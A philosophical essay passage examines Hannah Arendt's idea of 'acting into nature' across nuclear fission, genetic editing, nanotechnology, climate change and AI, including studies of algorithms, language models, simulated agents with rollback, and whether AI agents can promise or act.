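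Arendt was also partly wrong about which processes occur on earth without human action. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained fission chain reactions about two billion years ago. Her description better fits nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Oklo barely weakens her argument, though, because nobody alive in 1945 had to live with a natural reactor, and none had ever exploded over a city.

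The bomb mattered to her for political reasons too. Ashcroft (2024), in *Technology, Modernity, and the Possibility of Historical Understanding*, quotes her as saying that totalitarianism and the atomic bomb are the fundamental experiences of the age. Arendt thought a retreat from totalitarianism was at least conceivable in theory, but she saw no way to retreat from the possibility of annihilation.

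### The argument

Arendt never lists her premises, but they run roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can fully foresee or undo what an action sets going.
2. People can relieve this only by forgiving and promising, and both require other people.
3. Scientists and engineers now start new processes in nature, which is a form of action.
4. Nature can neither forgive nor promise.
5. Scientists and engineers have therefore brought unpredictability and irreversibility into a realm without a remedy.

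The argument is strongest on forgiveness. People can end a feud by changing their minds, because the feud consists of what they do to one another, but fallout continues whatever anyone decides. If the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* had forgiven the bomb's designers, they might have ended a quarrel, but the radioactive caesium would have kept decaying at the same rate.

"No remedy" is a slight overstatement. Forgiveness never repaired physical damage in human affairs either, as in the example of the tenants with the cold apartments. And people harmed by a natural process can still forgive, or refuse to forgive, the people who started it.

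### Human and physical unpredictability

Action is unpredictable because other people respond to it and newcomers keep arriving. Radioactive decay involves neither, so physicists can predict it more exactly than anyone can predict the course of a rent strike. They cannot say when a particular caesium-137 atom will decay, but they know that half of any large quantity will decay in about thirty years.

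The designers of the Bikini test missed a reaction that later physicists could calculate. More research can reduce this lack of foresight, but not the unpredictability that Arendt finds in human affairs.

So she does conflate the two, at least in her wording. In "The Concept of History", she makes a better version of the claim, writing that scientists can no longer rely on an unchallenged rule of law in nature once people decide to interfere. Read charitably, this means that natural laws still hold, but nobody can deduce from them which processes will occur, because that now depends partly on what people choose to start. For example, even perfect knowledge of uranium would not have let a physicist in 1900 predict the Manhattan Project.

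Some natural processes also resemble human affairs more than fission does. On the last pages of *The Human Condition*, Arendt mentions microbes that developed new strains resistant to antibiotics, though to make a different point. When doctors introduce a drug, most of the bacteria die, and the few that happen to carry a useful mutation multiply. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this in 1945, but he could not have said which strains would appear or when. The bacteria are not free, yet each new drug changes the conditions under which the next strain evolves. The unpredictability here does not depend on plurality in Arendt's sense, so her conclusion holds for reasons she did not give.

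### What people can stop

Arendt calls these processes "potentially irreversible", and she needs the qualifier because whether nuclear fission is reversible depends on whether one means the chain reaction or its products. A reactor's operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but they cannot stop the decay of the material it has already produced, some of which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

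The ozone layer is a more hopeful case. Chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans had been thinning it for decades when governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments later phased most of them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Nobody undid the original releases, but once people stopped adding to them, natural processes did most of the repair.

Nature cannot forgive, but some natural systems return to something like their earlier state when people leave them alone. Arendt overlooks this when she compares nature with human affairs. People who interfere with a natural system are lucky if it recovers, and they usually cannot know beforehand whether it will.

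### Promises about a technology

The Montreal Protocol is a promise among governments, and so was the treaty of August 1963 in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty could not remove the fallout already released, but it did stop the three governments from adding more. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

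Arendt's premises allow for this. Promising requires other people, and other people are present whenever somebody decides whether to start a natural process. The test ban fits her account of treaties in section 34 well, since it covered a few specified acts and left the rest of the arms race alone. Until the process begins, promising is as reliable as it is elsewhere in politics, and the remedy is missing only afterward.

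It often works badly, because everyone able to start the process has to join. Dupuy (2004), a French philosopher writing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, argued that a moratorium on research could only be worldwide, as could legal regulation in the short term. The best he hoped for was continuous study of the consequences that kept pace with the research and, if possible, stayed ahead of it. A single laboratory that releases a self-spreading organism may do far more harm than a single country that breaks a trade agreement.

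### Whether scientists act

In the closing pages of *The Human Condition*, Arendt writes that the capacity to act has become the "exclusive prerogative of the scientists". She finds this ironic because the public considered scientists the least practical and least political members of society. Since the seventeenth century, they had built organisations with their own moral standards and code of honour, and these had become some of the most effective sources of power in history. She thought the scientists' deeds now mattered more politically than most of what statesmen did.

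She then withdraws much of this claim. Scientists act into nature and not into the web of relationships, so their action does not reveal who they are or produce stories. This follows from her definitions. A uranium nucleus splits in the same way for anyone who hits it with a neutron, and strangers can repeat a good experiment. A measurement is therefore not personal to the physicist in the way that a speech at a meeting is personal to the tenant who gives it.

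But scientists do have stories. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, is as much a historical figure as most presidents. Arendt could answer that he became one by what he said and did among other people, when he recruited colleagues, advised governments, and opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. That answer is sound, but it means that scientists act into nature and among people at once, and that the ordinary remedies of forgiveness and promising apply to the political part of their work.

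Her qualification also weakens the step from science to action in the argument above. She says that scientists act "at least in the sense of the releasing of processes". But she derived the unpredictability of action from its fuller sense, in which people speak and respond to one another. Her conclusions about the tenant at the meeting therefore do not automatically apply to someone who only releases a process, and evidence of danger has to come from the particular process.

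### Genetics and nanotechnology

Arendt's examples of acting into nature are mostly nuclear, but Ashcroft points out that she also writes at the start of the book about attempts to create life in the test tube. Champlin (2015), in *Archimedes and the Anthropocene*, reads her as concerned with genetic manipulation and cloning as well as nuclear war. He argues that in both cases people change the frame of nature itself, not just something within it.

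Genetics changes the case because the altered being may be a person. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison, but the edits remain, and the girls may pass them on to their children. This matches Arendt's warning. But the girls will also grow up and learn what he did, and they can blame him, forgive him or decide that he is not very important to them. Acting into nature has here produced newcomers who can respond to what was done to them, so part of the process is back in the web of relationships. However, they could not take part in any promise before the edits were made.

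Nanotechnology raises the question of where making ends and acting begins. People often trace the field to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, as Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) recall in *Living with Uncertainty*. Feynman imagined a chemist writing down a substance and a physicist putting each atom where the chemist said. In Arendt's terms this is fabrication on a very small scale, with a model, a maker and a finished product.

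Other researchers had less controllable machines in mind. *Nanomachine*, an article on competing ideas of the molecular machine, contrasts the classical mechanism with a system of many elements whose interactions produce spontaneous and unpredictable behavior. It connects public concern with the second idea, especially with machines that could organize, repair and copy themselves. In the extreme scenario, known as "grey goo", they multiply out of control. This scenario is hypothetical, but an engineer who built such machines would no longer resemble Arendt's carpenter.

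Elsewhere Dupuy, who cites both Arendt and Anders, discusses the decision to use the atomic bomb alongside the changing role of the engineer as nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science converge. He calls the bomb a technology of death and the newer fields technologies of life, and finds it the most remarkable feature of the present that this distinction makes no difference. This extends Arendt's worry from weapons to inventions meant to help. Intentions still matter, however, because someone who means to help has a reason to stop when the harm appears.

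### Climate and the Anthropocene

Arendt died before climate change became a major public issue, but environmental writers have found much to use in her work. Mesly (2020), in *The Concept of Nature in the Thought of Hannah Arendt*, sorts them into two groups. One applies her ideas about labor and work to the waste and constant growth of modern economies. The other asks how environmental problems can become political, and usually it is this group that draws on her idea of acting into nature.

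Much of the recent discussion concerns the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the whole earth. Geologists rejected the proposal in March 2024, but the term remains common in other fields. In *World Is at Stake*, Čerkez (2021) argues that acting into nature culminates in the Anthropocene, because people have become one of the forces that form the geological record. He compares Arendt with the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who holds that the old distinction between human history and natural history has begun to collapse. Arendt wrote in 1958 that history and nature now met in technology.

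Chakrabarty hopes to recover a sense of reverence for the planet, but on Čerkez's reading, Arendt thought modern people had lost both wonder and reverence for good. Čerkez turns to her essay on the conquest of space, where she imagines a "new geocentrism" that would treat the earth as the center and home of mortal people, without returning to the belief that the sun goes round it.

Climate change fits Arendt's account of action better than her account of technology. Nobody who lit a furnace in 1850 intended to warm the planet, and the consequences reach people who had no part in the deed. But the main cause is the burning of coal, oil and gas, and she placed the coal-fired steam engine in the harmless first stage of technology, as a mere imitation of nature. Combustion already occurred in nature and became dangerous through its scale and duration. Anyone who extends acting into nature to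 the climate must therefore drop the requirement that nature would not produce the process itself, or apply that requirement to the warming rather than the combustion.

The extension to climate also changes who acts. A few hundred identifiable physicists and engineers designed the first bombs. Billions of people have contributed to warming, in very unequal amounts and mostly by doing ordinary things, so there is no single deed to forgive.

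Because emissions take time to show their effects, Champlin fears that by the time enough people see the damage to demand change, it will be too late. It will be too late to reverse some losses, such as extinct species, but each further ton of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so cutting emissions helps whenever it happens. He wants people to use their capacity to begin something new by acting politically now, as if they were already in the future. This advice does not depend on later cuts being useless.

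Mesly considers promising one of the most helpful tools for environmental politics. Arendt's warning against promises that cover the whole future applies here too. If a government promises to close its coal plants within ten years, other governments can check whether it has. But no government can promise what people will want from the climate in 2200, and those people will inherit the carbon dioxide whether or not they would have agreed to it.

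## Arendt's ideas in arguments about AI and human initiative

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt grouped computers with labor-saving machines, not with the technologies that act into nature. She saw logical reasoning as a kind of brain power, comparable to bodily strength, and computers as a faster substitute for it. If people were only animals with superior brains, she wrote, the new electronic machines would be "homunculi", or little artificial humans. She thought the machines showed only that Thomas Hobbes had been wrong to treat "reckoning with consequences" as the highest human capacity. Near the end of the book, she added that electronic instruments do such reckoning "much better than we ever could". She would therefore not have taken a machine's superior reasoning as a sign that it could act.

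In section 24, Arendt writes that if people did things without speaking, "performing robots" would take the place of acting people, and their achievements would be humanly incomprehensible. The robots stand for people whose deeds have no identifiable doer. She was not discussing machines that talk, although in the prologue she imagines people who can no longer understand what they do and need "artificial machines to do our thinking and speaking".

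### A process its makers may not be able to stop

In *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial*, Peter Levine connects that passage of the prologue with how developers produce AI. He quotes Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which describes current systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework in which the intelligence grows and do not design every detail. This sounds to Levine like Arendt's nightmare of a time when people cannot understand what they have done.

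In Arendt's terms, the change moves AI some way from fabrication towards action. Unlike a carpenter, who works from a design, a developer chooses the training data and the goal and finds out afterwards much of what the model can do. But a developer who cannot foresee what a process will produce may still be able to stop it.

In *Can We Stop Ourselves*, Berkowitz (2023) discusses the question of stopping through the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. Hinton feared that AI systems would learn unexpected behavior from their data, and that this would matter more as companies let them write and run their own code. He also expected the competition between Google and Microsoft to become a global race that only global regulation could stop. He doubted that regulation would work, because he thought companies and countries could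 develop AI in secret more easily than nuclear weapons.

Berkowitz calls AI a tool and places the danger in what people will do with it. He does not use Arendt's theory of action here. On his account, the thing nobody may be able to stop is a contest in which each company responds to the others. Such a contest is a process in the web of relationships, so promises can in principle interrupt it. Hinton's point about secrecy explains why promises might fail. Each government that signed the 1963 test ban could detect fallout from an atmospheric explosion, but a rival's training run leaves nothing comparable in the air.

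*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) uses Arendt's terms to discuss decisions made by algorithms. The article compares algorithms with nuclear technology and warns that algorithms "going wild" can be as unpredictable as human action, but lack the correctives of promising and forgiveness.

The comparison with fallout is only partly right. Unlike fallout, a program that ranks job applicants affects them through an employer who follows the ranking. The employer can stop using it, interview the people it rejected and apologise to them, and they can forgive him. The comparison fits better once thousands of people have copies of a program, because its maker can then withdraw it only if they all cooperate.

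### Decisions from past data

The main worry in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* is that algorithms will leave people fewer occasions to start something new. The article uses the term "Arendtian practices" for encounters in which people meet as equals, exchange opinions and reach a judgment together. These happen in parliaments, but also among colleagues, neighbours and parents at the same school.

One example is a group of strangers who start talking about a bestseller in a bookshop, recommend other novels to one another and found a book club. An online shop can recommend novels too, but it does this by comparing each customer's age, location and purchases with those of other customers. More data allows the shop to sort customers into finer categories, but in Arendt's terms these still describe only what the customers are, not who they are.

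Natality is the capacity to begin something new, whereas a program that selects job applicants by comparing them with past employees relies on the assumption that what made someone a good employee before will do so again. If the program rejects people before the interview stage, the employer never learns how well they would have done. Arendt made a related point about behaviorist theories, whose trouble, she thought, was that "they could become true". Similarly, an employer who hires only people who resemble his staff will keep collecting evidence that such people are the right ones to hire.

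Judgment, in Arendt's sense, means considering a particular case from other people's points of view when no rule settles it. A social worker may discover that no box on the form covers what matters about a client's life. On this basis the article concludes that algorithms can find new means but not new ends. Its example is IBM's Watson, which could invent recipes but could not realise that the guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems.

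That example has become outdated since 2021. A general-purpose language model can suggest the pizza if someone describes the evening to it, and it can propose a new aim for a social-work team. The team still has to decide whether to adopt the aim, but the article's argument can no longer rest on what software cannot suggest.

The article's argument about lost occasions is stronger because it applies even if the software works well. Suppose a team of welfare officers meets every morning to divide up its cases, and the office replaces the meeting with a program that does this faster. The officers lose the half-hour in which somebody might have said that they were pursuing the wrong goal. Each replacement can look harmless, and no single manager is responsible for their combined effect. The article predicts that executives will keep their meetings while people lower down lose theirs.

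In *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, the political scientist Carl Öhman expects AI to become genuinely innovative and perhaps to make interesting art. But he objects that its agency consists of digital remains, the accumulated traces of what people have already done. Even if AI were fair, unbiased and aligned with human values, he argues, its dominance would stall people's capacity to begin something new. He draws on Arendt's reading of a parable by Franz Kafka in which a man stands between the past pushing him forward and the future pushing him back. In her view, tradition used to bridge the two, and since it lost its authority people have had to keep the gap open themselves, which Öhman thinks they do by acting.

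AI systems are built from past data, but that alone cannot support this conclusion. Children also learn to speak from people who were there before them, and Arendt's newcomers always enter an existing web of relationships. Öhman must also assume that people will defer to what the systems produce. If a tenant asks a chatbot how earlier rent strikes succeeded and then calls a meeting, she has used the past to begin something, but if the tenants let the chatbot decide whether to strike, its output has replaced their own initiative.

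In a paper whose abstract Berkowitz (2022) reprints in *Arendt and Big Data*, Daniel Brennan warns that big data can reduce people to something calculable, which others can then manipulate. But he also argues that data could contribute to natality if it helped people think in Arendt's sense, as a conversation with oneself that unsettles fixed ideas. On this view, the danger depends on how people use the data, which is easier to defend than Öhman's claim about what data is.

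### Whether a language model has a self to disclose

Lukas Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, argues that language models cannot act in Arendt's sense, partly because whatever seems new in their output is an immediate effect of their training data and program, so they never break out of a chain of causes. This argument proves too much, since a determinist says the same about people, and Ohly replies only that people's prior assumptions do not determine whom they agree with. He also cites ChatGPT's tendency to summarise both sides of a question, but that reflects how its developers trained it. He grants that a model called Delphi does take sides, but dismisses its choice as calculation.

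Ohly's argument about the self is better. A person who adapts to her surroundings was already a distinct individual when she began to adapt. A language model serves many users at once and develops a different profile with each of them, and none of these profiles is the model itself. Ohly therefore thinks it remains open who is speaking when the model speaks. Levine makes a similar point by comparing a model with the American newsreader Walter Cronkite. Viewers could judge the man on the screen even though he was not in their living rooms. A language model has no particular perspective and no body that can suffer, so users can attend to the words but not to a speaker.

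People also ask these models to describe who they are. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) study autobiographies that users generate with ChatGPT. They argue that the program doesn't simply take over users' self-understanding, because users interpret, dispute and edit the text and show it to others. Arendt's distinction between who and what somebody is supports them. She thought that any attempt to put into words who somebody is turns into a list of qualities, and a generated life story has the same problem. If a woman tells her friends that the program got her wrong, and they disagree with her, they may learn more about who she is from that conversation than from the text.

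### Death, copying and rollback

Canhui Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, tries to bring part of this dispute into the laboratory. Liu, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that much of human social life is a way of coping with the fact that people die and that newcomers arrive knowing nothing. Liu separates three features of life in time:

- Horizon is how far ahead an agent reckons. Machines have one, and designers can adjust it.
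- Irreversibility is whether an act is settled once it has happened. Machines lack it by default, because an operator can save a program's state and restore it later.
- Succession is how a population replaces its members. People die and are born, whereas machines persist or give way to copies and replacements.

Liu cites Arendt on the newcomer and calls machine succession "anti-natal". Liu argues that a new model "inherits rather than arrives" because it starts from what its predecessor accumulated, while a child has to begin again and so reopens what the adults had settled.

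In the main experiment, simulated agents tried to match a hidden string of binary digits by making small changes. Liu varied what happened when an agent died. In one version, the program copied the agent's skill to a successor. In another, the skill vanished, and the successor could use only what earlier agents had put into a limited shared record. In a control version, every successor started from nothing, and the population stopped improving. Liu then gave untrained agents only the shared record, to measure how much of the population's skill existed outside its members.

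In a second experiment, agents watched others die and leave records that helped the survivors. They then decided whether to make a sacrifice to provide for a successor of their own. About nine in ten learned the pattern whether or not they could be copied, but the agents that could be copied chose differently from those that could not.

A third experiment was a trust game in which one agent invested before finding out whether the other would honour its commitment. In one version, the agents could take back a move.

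| Approximate result | Loss or commitment is final | Copying or rollback is possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill of individual agents | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Skill of newcomers given only the shared record | 0.93 | 0.50 (chance) |
| Provision for a successor | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Investment in the trust game | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The large gap in newcomers' skill comes mostly from the model's design. Copying agents left the record empty because Liu's model gave them no reason to write in it. When Liu let the habit of recording evolve but made it a burden on the agent, it did not reliably emerge, even where death destroyed skill. A weak advantage appeared at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one. Liu therefore claims only that loss makes a shared record necessary for skill to survive, not that loss produces such a record.

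Liu also compared the simulated families with real ones. The correlation between a parent's status and its offspring's was about 1.0 in the copying population, compared with about 0.55 among Chinese elites of the Tang dynasty, 0.39 among European nobles and 0.08 in Qing China, where examinations counted for more. Liu treats the match as consistent with the theory rather than as proof of a cause.

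None of this tests natality as Arendt meant it. She based it on each newcomer's uniqueness, whereas Liu equates it with having to start over in ignorance. The naive newcomer in the simulation works on the same hidden string as its predecessors, by the same method, and cannot decide that the string is not worth matching. Developers train some new models from random settings rather than from an old model, but starting from nothing does not by itself make a model a newcomer in Arendt's sense.

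Liu also ran several games with a leading language model. The clearest result came from a repeated game with a known last round, in which the model stopped cooperating with its partner near the end, an effect of about 0.89. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, the effect fell to zero. Liu infers that the model recognised a famous game rather than working out a strategy. The test had only three repetitions, so it justifies checking the labels in other studies but is weak evidence about language models in general.

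### What a rollback leaves in place

Liu concludes from the trust game that "reversible agents cannot promise". This is nearly true by definition inside the game, because an agent that can retract a commitment has not made one, but a rollback undoes much less outside a simulation.

Suppose the tenants let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, negotiate with their landlord. It writes him a letter saying they will resume paying rent on Friday if the boiler works by then. A tenant dislikes the offer and restores the program to the previous day's version. The landlord still has the letter and may already have paid a plumber. Restoring the program removes the agent's record of what it wrote but undoes nothing between the landlord and the tenants.

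An agent that works among people therefore starts processes as irreversible as anyone's, and its promises are less reliable because it is easy to reset. Arendt wrote that a promise needs other people who can confirm "the identity between the one who promises and the one who fulfils". After the reset, the program the landlord is dealing with has no trace of the offer. The tenants could keep a log and feed it back in, but the promise would then depend on them and their log.

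Liu's idea of a commitment also differs from Arendt's idea of a promise. For Liu, committing means giving up an option. In the rent strike, the family that had promised not to settle alone could still do so, and did. A promise is worth having because the person could break it and others trust her not to. A program that locks the rent in an account until the boiler works offers good security, but it doesn't require anyone to trust a promise.

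### Novelty, birth or a speaker

Whether AI could ever act depends on Arendt's criterion for action. If the criterion is novelty, AI has already met it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even approximating the answer slightly better than a standard method does is intractable. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Nobody had found one since Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002, so the AI cannot have copied its proof from past data. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* predicted that AI-generated art would recombine established patterns, usually with mediocre results, but this proof is not mediocre even if it recombines existing patterns.

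Moshkovitz found the text hard to follow and said it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson added the next day that people had so far understood hardly any of the proofs OpenAI had released. That recalls Arendt's robots, whose achievements nobody can comprehend. The resemblance is limited, though, because mathematicians can eventually work through an obscure proof, whereas the robots' achievements are incomprehensible because there is no doer who can explain what he is doing.

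Arendt would not have counted the proof as action in any case. She compares scientific cognition to fabrication because both have a definite aim and end when they reach it. The proof, however original, is a finished thing that others can use, like the table. She also writes in section 24 that the beginning in question is "not the beginning of something but of somebody", which novelty leaves out. Öhman is therefore right that innovation does not settle the matter.

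If acting requires being born, AI can't act, and any commitment an AI agent makes is a commitment by the people who put it to work. A landlord who receives a letter from an AI agent should therefore ask which tenant authorised it. This is a sensible rule for assigning responsibility, and organisations already follow a similar one, since a state is not born either and its treaties bind people who never signed them. But the rule excludes machines by definition, without explaining what being born contributes to keeping one's word, which is the gap Totschnig found in Arendt's account of natality.

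The text best supports the remaining answer, that action needs a speaker who shows who she is. An AI agent can produce the announcements that Arendt expects of an actor, so the dispute is over whether these announcements disclose anyone. Ohly's best argument applies to a model that serves millions of people under many profiles. It is weaker against a single agent that kept its memory for years and dealt with the same tenants, who could remind it of what it had said. Such an agent would meet more of Arendt's conditions for promising than today's chatbots do. Ohly could still answer that the agent's profile consists entirely of describable qualities.

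Arendt offers no test to decide this. She says that the "who" appears clearly to other people, but people also see a person where there isn't one. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum was shocked by how much users confided in ELIZA, his early program that imitated a therapist. So it would not be enough for an agent to seem like someone to the tenants, and their lawyer would be wise to get a human signature.

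Forgiveness raises the same difficulty. If a neighbour takes money from the strike fund, an agent that manages the fund can restore his access to it, but only the tenants can forgive him, because he wronged them. If the agent ruins the negotiations, the tenants can forgive the tenant who set it up. They cannot yet forgive the agent, because people forgive for the sake of who somebody is. They can retrain or delete it, which in Arendt's terms is how a maker deals with an unsuccessful object.
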